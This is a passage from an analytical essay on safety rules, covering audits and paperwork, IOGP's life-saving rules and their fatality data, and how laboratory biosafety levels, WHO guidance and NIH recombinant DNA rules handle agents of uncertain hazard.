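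These studies don't show that minor injuries protect people, because they count reported incidents, and a workplace whose managers dislike bad news will report fewer. Dekker says that a target of zero injuries can make this worse by encouraging companies to reclassify injuries or discourage reports, for instance by testing injured workers for drugs. A company that does this may record fewer injuries while knowing less about its hazards.

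### What audits find

An audit is supposed to catch this by comparing the documents with the work. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, note that researchers have seldom studied how well safety audits perform. According to a short summary by Bateman, of the magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson's research found that audits did not detect the weak signals that precede disasters and served more as a source of comfort.

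But sometimes auditors find the problem and nobody fixes it. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* describes the explosion on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people five years after an audit. The fire pumps were switched to manual, and the staff could not reach the controls to start them. It also describes a New Jersey Transit train crash in September 2016 that killed one person and injured 114. An audit had already called for onboard emergency tools and working fire extinguishers, but they were not available when the train crashed. Better auditors would not have helped there, because the railroad lacked somebody with the money and authority to act on the report.

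Auditors also differ in what they notice. A fish farm manager told Størkersen and colleagues about an auditor who had lived through a serious chemical accident and cared a great deal about chlorine and acids but much less about other things. Other auditors might walk past a crane in terrible condition. Staff learn each auditor's interests and prepare accordingly, so a good audit result may partly reflect how well they know the auditor.

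### What paperwork costs and what removing it might do

Reliable figures on how much time and money compliance takes are scarce. Hale and colleagues report that senior managers in Australia spent 25% of their time on compliance, but the figure comes from companies' submissions to a business association in 2005, and companies that want fewer regulations have reason to estimate high. Hale and colleagues also cite an American estimate that compliance costs small firms 30 to 36% more per employee than large ones. The difference is plausible because a firm with ten workers needs about as long to read a regulation as a firm with a thousand.

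Some evidence on which safety activities are worth the time comes from Hallowell and Gambatese, who asked a panel of construction experts to rate them. The panel gave the highest ratings to support from senior managers, careful choice and management of subcontractors, and involving workers. Inspections, safety meetings and analyses of job hazards came in the middle, and written policies, record-keeping, incident investigations and emergency planning came near the bottom. The panel gave opinions and did not compare injury rates, and an emergency plan may look useless until it is needed. Dekker therefore goes too far in concluding that the low-rated activities make "no real safety difference".

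Removing paperwork may be the best way to find out what it was doing, but Raheemy and colleagues warn that removing too much could weaken real protection. They also say that more evidence is needed before anyone can claim that clutter causes serious injuries, and they found relatively few peer-reviewed studies devoted to identifying and removing it. A construction company could test a form by dropping it at half of its sites, chosen at random, and keeping it at the others. Inspectors could then check whether crews at both groups of sites still shored their trenches and clipped on their harnesses, so the company would not have to wait for somebody to get hurt.

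Until there are better trials, managers must rely mainly on practical advice. In their chapter of Le Coze and Journé's volume, Kristine Størkersen and Håkon Fyhn suggest that staff and managers go through the tasks that seem meaningless together. Sometimes a task is useful to somebody else, and explaining this to the person doing it is enough. Sometimes another department or a computer should do it. Otherwise the company should drop it, once its auditors agree. Some companies have instead tried to focus attention on a few absolute rules, usually while keeping the rest.

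This advice comes from two decades of fieldwork, not a test of the method. Many organisations that tried to simplify their systems ended up with at least as many procedures as before. Computers do not necessarily help either. Størkersen and Fyhn visited "paper-free" building sites, where work was supposed to follow digital models, and found builders using paper drawings at every one, sometimes in secret. The models were never perfect, and builders could write corrections on paper without stopping work.

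### Why keep the documents

Despite these problems, an organisation without documents would be harder to hold to account. BAE Systems had recorded which hazards it left open, which helped Haddon-Cave show how the Nimrod's safety case had failed. Any competent reader of those records could have found the same gaps before the fire. JCO's managers, by contrast, kept their illegal manual from the regulator because they expected the regulator to reject it.

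Documents also outlast staff. A new supervisor can read why a valve must open slowly even after everyone who saw the pipe crack has retired. And a written requirement gives an inspector grounds to act before anyone is hurt.

*Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, England's health safety investigation body, credits formal safety management systems with "transformative reductions in harm" in aviation, nuclear power and rail, where regulators made safety management compulsory. These industries also acquired much better equipment, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the systems. Størkersen and colleagues, however, note that accidents were more frequent in the period after safety management regulation arrived, but it is just as hard to tell what caused that increase.

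HSSIB does add the important condition that people must check honestly whether controls are working, and "not to produce comfort". In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) asked Australian inspectors what evidence they had that regulating management systems improves frontline work. Inspectors can examine both management systems and frontline work, using documents to decide where to look. For example, an inspector who reads that a platform keeps its fire pumps on automatic can go and check the switch.

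## Short lists of absolute life-saving rules

When a safety manual grows too long for anyone to know, some companies pick out a few rules that nobody may break and print them on a card. They call these golden, cardinal or life-saving rules. The best-documented list comes from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP).

IOGP wanted each rule to describe a simple action that the worker controls and other people can observe. Each rule has an icon and a few statements in the first person, such as "I never walk under a suspended load". IOGP describes the rules as a final barrier for when training, procedures and management systems have failed.

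The rules are based on records of deaths rather than injuries. This makes sense because injuries can become less frequent without deaths doing the same, as the Finnish figures suggested. *Industry Safety Data*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' journal JPT, reports that injuries became less frequent among IOGP's members between 2014 and 2016 while the fatal accident rate rose.

### Nine rules from ten years of deaths

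IOGP published its first Life-Saving Rules, a set of 18, in 2010. They drew on 1,484 fatal incidents and 1,173 "high potential" events (Carvalho, Walker and colleagues, 2020, *Data driven update to industry Life-Saving Rules*). To shorten the list, a task force studied the 710 deaths that members reported from 2008 to 2017 (IOGP, 2018).

The task force set aside air crashes, assaults and process safety events (such as explosions and large leaks) because the rules were meant for actions within an individual's control. It also set aside 45 deaths with too little information to judge, which left 405. The task force wrote nine rules that, in its judgement, would have prevented or mitigated 330 of these deaths, or 81%.

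| Rule | What the worker must do, in brief | Deaths covered |
|---|---|---|
| Line of fire | Keep clear of moving objects, vehicles, pressure releases and dropped objects | 135 |
| Driving | Wear a seatbelt, keep to the speed limit, leave the phone alone, be rested | 45 |
| Safe mechanical lifting | Check the equipment and load, obey barriers, never walk under a load | 38 |
| Working at height | Inspect fall protection and stay tied to an approved anchor point | 33 |
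| Energy isolation | Isolate, lock and tag every energy source, then test that no energy remains | 26 |
| Confined space | Get authorisation, and confirm the air tests, attendant and rescue plan | 21 |
| Bypassing safety controls | Get authorisation before disabling safety equipment or departing from a procedure | 16 |
| Work authorisation | Have a valid permit where the job needs one, and stop if conditions change | 10 |
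| Hot work | Before welding or similar work, remove flammable material and get authorisation | 6 |

The line-of-fire rule covers the most deaths, but it is the least like a bright line, a limit so clear that nobody has to interpret it. Anyone killed by a falling pipe was in its path, so the rule fits such deaths almost automatically, but it doesn't tell a worker beforehand which spot will be dangerous. IOGP calls it a "different kind of rule", meant to make people more aware of their surroundings. The other eight rules account for 195 of the 405 deaths. Some of their requirements are also hard to check, since a supervisor can see whether a driver is wearing a seatbelt but not whether the driver is rested.

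The shorter list covers fewer dangers. IOGP dropped excavation because collapsing trenches and ground disturbance caused only 2% of deaths. It also asks companies not to add rules, so that contractors, who do about 80% of the industry's work, can learn one list for all their clients. A company that digs a lot of trenches must manage that danger some other way.

### The claim of 376 lives

The task force later found that the nine rules also applied to 46 of the process safety deaths it had set aside, bringing the total to 376. IOGP says following the rules could have saved these people. The figure is an upper limit, because it assumes everyone would have followed every rule every time. It also relies on analysts who knew how each accident ended.

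Most of these ten years came after IOGP had published its first set of rules, which covered much the same hazards. Publishing rules was clearly not enough to prevent these deaths, though some of the victims' employers may not have adopted them. If all 376 deaths involved a broken rule, a campaign that cut rule-breaking by a fifth would have saved about 75 people over the ten years, assuming the breaches it prevented were as dangerous as the rest.

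The task force also wrote the rules to fit these deaths, so later deaths are a fairer test of its choices. *IOGP Safety Report Shows Reduction in Fatal Accidents*, in HSE Now, a petroleum industry newsletter unconnected with Britain's HSE, reports that at least 23 of the 27 fatal incidents in 2018 related to the rules. The list therefore seems to cover the right hazards.

But if the rules were preventing many of the deaths they cover, those deaths should become a smaller share of the total. IOGP estimated that its first set of rules could have prevented about 70% of deaths from 1991 to 2010, before the rules existed. The share of fatal incidents related to the rules was 58% in 2016, 87% in 2017 and 85% in 2018. These figures are based on different versions of the rules and only about 30 incidents a year, but there is no sign in them that the covered deaths are disappearing.

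### Shell's 75% fall in deaths

Shell introduced 12 life-saving rules in 2009. Gordon Ballard, then IOGP's executive director, wrote in JPT's *Safety* (2017) that deaths at the company had since fallen by 75% and lost-time injuries by 35%. He didn't give a comparison group or the number of deaths. If deaths had fallen from eight to two, for example, luck could explain part of the change.

Deaths were also falling across the industry. The yearly figures in IOGP's *Safety in numbers* (2016) and *Safety performance in 2017* (2018) add up to 182 deaths from 2014 to 2017. That leaves 528 of the 710 deaths for 2008 to 2013, an average of 88 a year. In 2016, the last full year before Ballard's article, there were 50 deaths, 43% fewer. Ballard's figure for Shell is a 75% fall, so the industry trend could explain 43 of those 75 percentage points, a little over half.

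This estimate is rough, partly because a count of deaths ignores how many hours people worked. The fatal accident rate corrects for this by counting deaths per 100 million hours worked. It was 1.03 in 2014 and 1.45 in 2015. In 2016 there were four fewer deaths than in 2015, but the rate rose by 19% because reported hours had fallen by 22%, according to IOGP's *New safety data shows need for Life-Saving Rules*. Shell's deaths could also have fallen partly because its workers worked fewer hours, and Ballard did not say whether he had allowed for this. But many other companies had similar rules, and those rules may explain some of the industry's improvement. If so, subtracting the whole trend would understate what the rules achieved.

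IOGP predicted that its revised rules would bring a "step change" in deaths and serious injuries. It reports that the rate fell to about 1.0 in 2018, the year it published the rules, but was 1.28 in 2022 before dropping to 0.82 in 2023. One good year doesn't establish a step change, and nobody can tell from these averages which companies were using the rules.

Independent evaluations of these lists are scarce. *Golden safety rules* (Fraser and Colgan, 2017) surveyed companies in several industries, but a survey of opinion cannot show how many deaths the rules prevent. A better study would introduce the rules at different sites at different times, as the English infection programme did with intensive care units. It would count breaches, because deaths are too rare to compare.

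Shell has since replaced its 12 rules with IOGP's nine. Preparations began in 2020 for a launch in 2021. According to JPT's *Transition to Industry Life-Saving Rules Embeds Human Performance in Practice*, Shell switched mainly because it wanted the line-of-fire rule, its major suppliers wanted one standard, and it preferred the first-person wording, which it thinks encourages workers to discuss what makes a rule hard to follow. These reasons are sensible, but they aren't evidence that the nine rules prevent more deaths than the 12 did.

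### The case for bright lines

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues for firm rules in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* on grounds that don't depend on these figures. In risk management, people weigh the dangers of each case, but he argues that this gives very little guidance to the person who has to act. A welder at the door of a tank can't calculate the chance that the air inside will kill her, and she may have a crew waiting. Hopkins wants organisations to turn their risk analysis into rules for such people wherever possible. He would do the same for design and investment decisions, though he accepts that this is more controversial.

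One of his main examples is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people in temporary trailers. Eleven of them were in a contractor's trailer less than 150 feet from the unit that exploded. A checklist required a special analysis for any trailer to be placed less than 350 feet from a process unit.

According to Webb's *Prescription* (2009), the engineer leading the review correctly answered "No" but mistook another form for the analysis, so nobody did it. His team discussed the danger of a forklift truck hitting a pedestrian but not the danger of explosions, although the unit's venting system had been involved in eight serious incidents in the previous ten years or so.

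Webb argues against relying on rules. He thinks the team was trying to complete a procedure instead of managing a risk, and he estimates that five or six of the trailer's 22 occupants would have died even at 350 feet. Yet his evidence also supports Hopkins. The analysis, if done, would have predicted no deaths and led to the site's approval. A flat ban on trailers within 350 feet would have roughly halved the deaths in that trailer.

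The checklist's 350-foot distance only led to another form, so it was not a bright line. It was also too short, because the explosion collapsed the roof of a trailer almost 600 feet away. A bright line can protect people from a bad analysis on the day, but any mistake in choosing the number stays in the rule.

### Exceptions and missing equipment

Absolute rules have exceptions. A worker may disable an alarm or depart from a procedure with authorisation, and the rules on confined spaces, hot work and permits also require someone's approval. These rules move discretion from the worker to someone who is ideally under less pressure. If workers cannot follow a rule, for example because a vehicle has no seatbelt, IOGP tells them to stop, call a supervisor and carry out a risk assessment. They still have to make the case-by-case assessment that Hopkins wants to spare them, but they do it with help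 and with the job stopped.

IOGP also lists conditions that employers must provide, including anchor points, seatbelts, training and the freedom to stop work without adverse consequences. These conditions are hard to reconcile with its claim that the worker has complete control over the final barrier. For example, the steel erector had very little control because his employer gave him a harness but nothing to attach it to.

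Such problems may be common. In Chemical Processing's podcast *Challenge the Illusion of Safety*, Alex Fernando and Warren Smith of Incident Analytics discuss their research on more than 10,000 incidents in 12 countries, which found that many safety controls were difficult or unworkable in practice. The podcast's summary gives no percentage, but employers should not assume that their own controls are an exception.

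### Punishment and silence

After an accident, people tend to want more inspections and heavier penalties, and *Health and Safety Rule Violations* (Mascini, 2005) calls this response almost automatic. A short list of absolute rules invites the same response even before an accident, because a rule that people can break without consequence hardly seems absolute. The blog post *Golden Safety Rules* mentions two workers whom the mining company BHP sacked for breaching its life-saving rules, and who got their jobs back after the courts found the dismissals unfair.

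The threat of dismissal gives people a reason to keep quiet. Another post, *Risk Aversion Safety Procedures*, describes a hypothetical supervisor who sees his best worker break a golden rule while everybody waits to see what he will do. If he acts, he may lose the worker, and if he doesn't, the crew learns that the rule is negotiable. When nobody else is watching, the easiest choice is to pretend he didn't see it.

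IOGP knows of cases where people did not report a breach or step in, often to avoid getting a colleague into trouble, and the colleague then died. It says it does not want reporting to go "underground", but it leaves penalties to each company and treats every breach as a violation, even when an investigation shows that nobody could have died. This keeps the rule simple, but workers with a harsh employer risk the same punishment for admitting a harmless breach as for admitting a dangerous one. Nobody knows how many reports each dismissal deters, because hidden breaches leave no record.

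IOGP does advise companies to look for causes before punishing anyone. One member company re-examined 353 incidents it had labelled as possible violations. In 90% of them it found causes in the system, such as unclear procedures, lack of resources, or poor labels and tools. IOGP infers that very few were actual violations, but that doesn't follow, because situational violations are deliberate even though they have causes in the system.

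Much of the punishment is likely to fall on contractors, who do most of the work. They also accounted for 26 of the 33 deaths in 2017, according to JPT's *Safety Performance in 2017*. A client can have a contractor's employee removed from a site without dismissing anybody itself. Yet the client often controls the schedule, the equipment and, as at Texas City, the location of the contractors' trailers. IOGP acknowledges that those responsible for providing the right conditions may also face consequences, but every rule begins with "I" and is addressed to the person doing the job.

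### Comparing the card with the manual

| | Short list | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Nine headings fit on a card, though they contain 34 separate points | Nobody can remember it all, so people must look things up |
| Coverage | Common ways for individual workers to die | Any hazard its authors have thought of, including rare ones |
| Enforcement | Supervisors can check the same few things every day, but harsh penalties discourage reporting | There are too many rules to enforce evenly |
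| Exceptions | The worker stops and asks | The authors write them in, which makes the manual longer |

The greatest advantage of a short list is probably that it can be enforced. *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules*, a Canadian report, cites research in which people deliberately departed from procedures in nearly half of day-to-day operations, even in the most reliable organisations. No company can punish every departure, so under a full manual the people punished are largely those who have accidents. With nine rules, a supervisor has some chance of enforcing them equally on everyone.

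The main weakness of short lists is that they leave out many hazards, especially those that cause disasters. SustainAbility's *Golden Rules to Improve Process Safety Behaviour* observes that most oil companies' golden rules cover hazards such as lifting and electricity but not major accidents. Process safety events caused 18% of the deaths IOGP studied, about 128, and IOGP's nine rules applied to only 46 of those. APPEA's *Process Safety Guide* (2016), from the Australian oil and gas industry's association, addresses this gap with a second set of golden rules, arranged by project stage from exploration to decommissioning. That may work if designers and operators each need to learn only their own part, but if a company keeps adding lists, they will eventually amount to another manual.

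Companies keep the full manual alongside the short list because the list doesn't work alone. IOGP says its rules rely on an existing management system, and several would make no sense without one. A worker cannot get a valid permit where there is no permit system, or ask to depart from a procedure that doesn't exist. The card can remind a fitter to isolate a pump before opening it, but he may need the manual to find every valve that feeds it.

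## Biosafety levels as fixed rules for agents of uncertain hazard

Microbiologists sometimes have to handle a newly discovered virus, and no instrument can measure how dangerous it is. Their main safeguard is the containment level, a fixed set of practices, equipment and building features for laboratory work with biological agents, which are bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that can make people ill. Americans call the four containment levels biosafety levels (BSL) 1 to 4, and the AI company Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after them.

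### Four levels and four risk groups

Many of the precautions guard against aerosols, which are particles or droplets small enough to inhale. Ordinary tasks such as spinning a tube in a centrifuge can produce them without anyone noticing. Staff therefore do riskier work in a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it. The table gives the main features of each level, and each level adds to the one below it.

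| Level | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Basic hygiene, such as washing hands and not eating | Coat and gloves; work on an open bench | Ordinary laboratory with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Restricted entry, warning signs, training on the particular agent | Safety cabinet for tasks that may create splashes or aerosols | Self-closing doors; means of sterilising waste |
| BSL-3 | Tightly controlled entry and closer supervision | Safety cabinet for all work with the agent; respirators where needed | Two sets of doors; air flows into the laboratory and never on to other rooms |
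| BSL-4 | Change of clothes on entry, shower on leaving, daily checks of containment and life support | Full-body suit with its own air supply, or a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves | Separate building or isolated zone with filtered air |

People often confuse these levels with risk groups (called hazard groups in Britain), which classify the agent. In HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026), Group 1 agents are unlikely to cause human disease. Group 2 agents can make workers ill but are unlikely to spread to the community. Group 3 agents cause severe disease and may spread, but there is usually an effective vaccine or treatment. Group 4 agents cause severe disease and are likely to spread, and there is usually no effective vaccine or treatment.

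The group therefore depends on medicine as well as biology. HSE placed three tick-borne viruses, including the one that causes Omsk haemorrhagic fever, in Group 3 after new advice about vaccines, although the viruses had not changed. A biosafety level describes a room and how people behave in it. According to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, the levels "correlate with but do not equate to" the groups.

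### How a laboratory chooses a level

An American researcher usually starts with the agent's risk group and the biosafety level recommended for it in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Agent Summary Statements*, the manual's section on individual agents, describes these recommendations as only a starting point.

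The researcher then considers the task. Growing a virus produces far more of it than a patient's sample contains, whereas a sample treated with a chemical that destroys the virus may be harmless. She also has to consider the equipment and her staff's training. At institutions with NIH funding, a biosafety committee has to approve many of these plans.

This assessment is a process rule, but the biosafety level it produces is a set of action rules. An inspector can therefore check the doors, the airflow and the cabinet without repeating the researcher's reasoning.

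Britain connects the two schemes more tightly, with regulations that pair each hazard group with the containment level of the same number, so Group 3 agents normally require Containment Level 3. HSE allows some exceptions. For example, staff who test blood for bloodborne viruses may not need every Level 3 measure, because the virus is unlikely to reach them through the air unless they grow or concentrate it. But supervision and training should still meet Level 3 standards. A laboratory that thinks its weakened strain belongs in a lower group must get HSE to agree that its risk assessment is adequate before reclassifying the strain.

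HSE tells laboratories not to assume that unlisted agents are harmless, to choose the higher group when unsure between two, and to put any virus isolated from humans in at least Group 2 until there is evidence that it is unlikely to cause disease. Under NIH's guidelines, too, an unlisted agent is not automatically in Group 1.

These defaults settle in advance which precautions to take when an agent's hazard is uncertain. They are sensible because too strict a level only wastes time and money, while too lax a level could start an outbreak. The navy lets any sailor halt a landing for a similar reason, since a needless halt does less harm than a crash. The weakness of the defaults in Britain is that the person who wants to do the experiment chooses the provisional group. She probably knows the most about the agent, but she also has the most to gain from a lower group.

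### A new coronavirus

The first laboratories to receive samples of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, had very little information for assessing its risks. On 17 January, the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Laboratory testing for 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) in suspected human cases* (2020), which adapted its existing advice on MERS, a disease caused by a related virus. On 2 February, the CDC acknowledged in its *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) that it did not fully understand how the virus caused disease or spread.

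Both agencies set biosafety levels before finding out, and they varied the level by task instead of putting all work with the virus at the highest one. The CDC allowed routine work on inactivated samples at BSL-2, required a safety cabinet for tasks such as diluting live samples, and recommended against growing the virus anywhere below BSL-3. It also told laboratories to assess whether their own circumstances, such as a very large number of tests, called for more precautions. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), issued ten days later, also set a higher level for growing the virus than for testing samples.

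If every test had required BSL-3, few hospitals could have tested their patients. But if any laboratory with a cabinet could have grown the virus, many more people would have handled large amounts of it before there was a vaccine. Requiring BSL-3 only for growing the virus was a good compromise, because the agencies could be confident that growth multiplies the danger even without knowing how dangerous the virus was.

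They filled other gaps by analogy. WHO recommended bleach and alcohol because the new virus was genetically similar to the MERS virus, so disinfectants that destroy such viruses would probably work on it too. The analogy was good for disinfectants but would have been a poor guide to how the disease spreads, since people often pass on SARS-CoV-2 before they feel ill.

The rules changed as knowledge grew. The CDC revised its guidelines after eight days, partly to specify that the cabinet must be certified, according to CDC's *Lab Update* (2020). By the time WHO published its *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2024), vaccines were available and the common strains were well understood.

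| Task | WHO's advice in February 2020 | WHO's advice in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests on patients' samples | BSL-2, with untreated samples in a safety cabinet | The same, though trained staff may run some rapid tests on an open bench |
| Growing the virus | BSL-3 | BSL-2 or higher after a risk assessment; BSL-3 for high concentrations of worrying variants or poorly understood strains |

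WHO kept BSL-3 for strains whose behaviour is still unknown, so uncertainty remains a reason for stricter containment. Britain moved SARS-CoV-2 down to Hazard Group 2 in March 2026, more than six years after the virus appeared. How much research the strict rule delayed in the meantime is hard to estimate. WHO advised laboratories that couldn't meet its conditions to send their samples elsewhere. This takes time, but a laboratory that couldn't contain the virus had no safe way to work faster.

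### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA guidelines

Biologists tested this kind of precaution for longer in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer genes. Nobody had evidence either way. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and they largely complied.

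In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on physical barriers and careful technique. They recommended that nobody do the most dangerous experiments yet.

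NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which resemble today's biosafety levels, and three grades of weakened bacteria. It banned some experiments, including copying the DNA of the most dangerous germs. Nobody could measure the risks of the rest, so NIH ranked them by how closely the species that supplied the DNA was related to humans, on the theory that DNA from close relatives was more likely to contain viruses that infect people. Researchers who wanted to copy random pieces of primate DNA therefore needed a P4 laboratory, or a P3 laboratory and the safest grade of bacteria.

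Researchers soon found that K-12, the *E. coli* strain most laboratories used, survived poorly in the human gut. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested the danger directly in a maximum-containment laboratory by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and most of the mice did not become infected.

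NIH loosened the guidelines in stages starting in 1978. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments needed only modest containment, and many were exempt from the guidelines.

This history is a good argument for precaution, even though the strict rules probably prevented little harm. No epidemic followed when NIH relaxed them, so the original danger was probably small. The rules were more like insurance against a danger that was still uncertain. They delayed research by years and left researchers competing for scarce high-containment laboratories, but the burden was limited because NIH was willing to change the rules and scientists could study the danger safely. If the guidelines had also prevented the mouse experiments, NIH would have had much less reason to relax them.

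Polyoma was also a convenient test, since a mouse virus is a reasonable stand-in for a human virus and mice are cheap. Researchers can't always measure a hazard on a small scale without creating it.

NIH relaxed the biosafety levels much faster than it corrected the scope of its guidelines. The guidelines still apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, so a local committee may have to review work on a low-risk bacterium with an added gene, but they do not cover research on a dangerous natural virus. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) acknowledged that the guidelines were nearly 50 years old and proposed replacing them with a policy that covers both kinds of research.

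### Why WHO dropped the fixed levels

The first three editions of WHO's laboratory biosafety manual, beginning in 1983, described agents by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) stopped organising its advice around the four levels. WHO said the old scheme had led people to believe that an agent's risk group directly determines the level of laboratory it needs. The risk also depends on what people do with the agent and how competent they are. For example, WHO notes that a vial of blood containing Ebola virus is no danger to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

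WHO calls it a "misconception" that an agent's risk group corresponds directly to a biosafety level. This is a little unfair to the British, whose regulations do match groups to levels. But their exceptions for blood tests and weakened strains show that the matching level is often wrong for a particular task.

A laboratory using the new manual goes through five steps:

1. Gather information about the agent, the procedure, the equipment, the building and the staff.
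2. Estimate how likely an exposure is and how bad the consequences would be, then decide whether the risk is acceptable.
3. Choose a strategy for reducing any unacceptable risk, such as using a weaker strain or a smaller amount.
4. Select the precautions, put them in place and check that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Review the decision when the work, the staff or the state of knowledge changes.

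WHO separates likelihood from consequences because they have different causes. If a tiny dose of an agent can infect someone, an exposure is more serious, but a spill is no more likely. Shaking or spinning a sample makes an exposure more likely, whatever the sample contains. A disease that is already common locally may do less harm if it escapes, because fewer people are susceptible. In WHO's example matrix for combining the two estimates, a severe outcome is a high risk if it is possible and a very high risk if it is likely.

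The precautions come in three sets. Core requirements, such as good technique, training and safe waste disposal, apply to all laboratory work with biological agents. Heightened control measures are extra precautions that a laboratory selects when the core requirements do not reduce the risk enough. Maximum containment measures are strict, highly detailed precautions for work that could have catastrophic consequences.

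ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, reports in its *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) that the heightened measures cover what used to be BSL-2 and BSL-3, while the maximum measures correspond to BSL-4 and can still be considered prescriptive. WHO therefore left laboratories little choice about the basics or the most dangerous work, and gave them most of their new discretion over the work in between.

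### Better access and weaker enforcement

The main benefit is that a laboratory can spend its money on the precautions its work needs. BSL-3 ventilation is expensive to build and maintain, and useless when the power fails. WHO notes that newer techniques, such as genetic tests, have reduced the need to grow large quantities of an agent. A district hospital with a good safety cabinet and well-trained staff might therefore test for a dangerous disease safely, where a rule based only on the risk group would have required a laboratory it could not afford. WHO argues that this will give more countries access to testing and research without making it less safe. The reasoning is good, but WHO does not support this forecast with a comparison of infection rates.

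Critics of judgement-based rules worry that they are hard to enforce. An inspector can see whether air flows into a room, but she must know microbiology well to tell whether a laboratory has underestimated a risk. WHO accepts that assessments and precautions may vary considerably between laboratories, partly because their resources differ. A laboratory short of money has a reason to conclude that its existing precautions are enough. WHO warns against accepting more risk to save resources, but the laboratory's own organisation decides, within national law, what risk is acceptable.

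Small laboratories may also have trouble with the assessment process, as small companies do with other process rules. WHO's templates and separate guide to risk assessment should help, though a clinic could fill in a template just to satisfy an auditor.

A fixed level can also mislead. The label "BSL-3" on a door describes the room, and managers who rely on it may not ask whether the people inside know how to handle the agent. Levels are easier to enforce partly because they cover things inspectors can easily check, which are not always the things that matter most.

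The case for judgement is weakest for unknown agents. WHO says there may be too little information about a new agent for a full risk assessment, and advises laboratories to treat all the material as potentially infectious. National authorities or WHO may then issue special guidelines, so in practice a laboratory facing a new virus follows a fixed rule written by others.

WHO's own coronavirus advice supports this. When WHO issued it in February 2020, the new manual was almost ready, and the advice used the new terms "core requirements" and "heightened control measures". But it also specified which of the old levels laboratories should use, and the 2024 update still translates the heightened measures into BSL-2 and BSL-3. Laboratories around the world already knew what those levels meant, which is very useful in an emergency.

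### American and British rules in 2026

The United States has kept the four levels, but CDC describes its manual as advisory and bases it on "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means assessing the particular procedure. CDC says no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions. Its approach is therefore closer to WHO's than it appears. Both want laboratories to assess the task, but CDC expresses the result as a level and WHO expresses it as a selection of precautions.

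Enforcement in the United States is patchy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety carries legal penalties, apart from a programme that covers only certain dangerous agents and toxins. Federal policies generally do not apply to privately funded research. NIH relies on its power to withdraw funding to enforce its rules.

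NIH released a draft of its new policy on 19 August 2026, and is accepting comments until 19 October. It plans to publish a final version this autumn, according to slides from NIH (2026), and the rules would take effect six months later. A table of changes published by NIH (2026) shows who would decide what:

| Decision | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering containment for a Group 2 agent | NIH must approve | Local committee decides |
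| Lowering containment for a Group 3 or 4 agent | NIH must approve | NIH must approve the first time, and the local committee decides once NIH has approved the agent at lower containment |
| Approving certain low-risk experiments | Full committee | One or more committee members may approve for the whole committee |

For a new agent with no established group or level, the committee would have to ask NIH for a minimum level and could not approve the research until NIH answered. The draft gives local people more discretion over familiar agents and less over unfamiliar ones. This seems right, because a university committee can draw on its past reviews of similar experiments when the agent is familiar, but has no such experience with a new virus. But if hundreds of committees ask about the same virus in one week, NIH will need to answer them all at once, as the CDC did in 2020.

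NIH is also asking whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, especially for genetically modified agents. ABSA International (2026), which had surveyed biosafety professionals, wanted NIH to base oversight on risk instead of research technique, but to keep the risk groups. This is reasonable because, even if a germ's risk group does not settle its biosafety level, it saves each laboratory from reassessing how dangerous a familiar germ is.

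Risk-based rules are not always more permissive. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a White House policy released in July 2026 replaced oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on the possible consequences of the research. The policy also restricts two whole categories of research, including "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* states that research the agency has identified as potentially belonging to this category remains paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The government has judged the possible consequences too serious to leave the decision to the laboratory.

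### What laboratory infections can tell us

Records of laboratory infections are too poor to compare how many people become infected under fixed levels and under local judgement. In 1976, the American microbiologist Robert Pike published an analysis of 3,921 laboratory infections collected from published reports and surveys. Fewer than one in five followed a known accident. In most of the other cases, people had worked with the agent or near it, and nobody could say how they had caught it. Aerosols were a plausible explanation, which is part of the case for safety cabinets.

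A 2024 review by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 people infected in laboratories between 2000 and 2021, eight of whom died. It also found 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. That is about 14 infections a year worldwide, but the true number is almost certainly much higher, because journals are more likely to publish unusual cases than ordinary ones and laboratories have little reason to publicise their mistakes. Someone who catches a common infection such as salmonella may also never learn that it came from work.

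Even a complete count of infections would not give infection rates without the hours people worked at each level. A higher rate at BSL-3 than at lower levels would not show that its precautions work badly, because the agents there are more dangerous.

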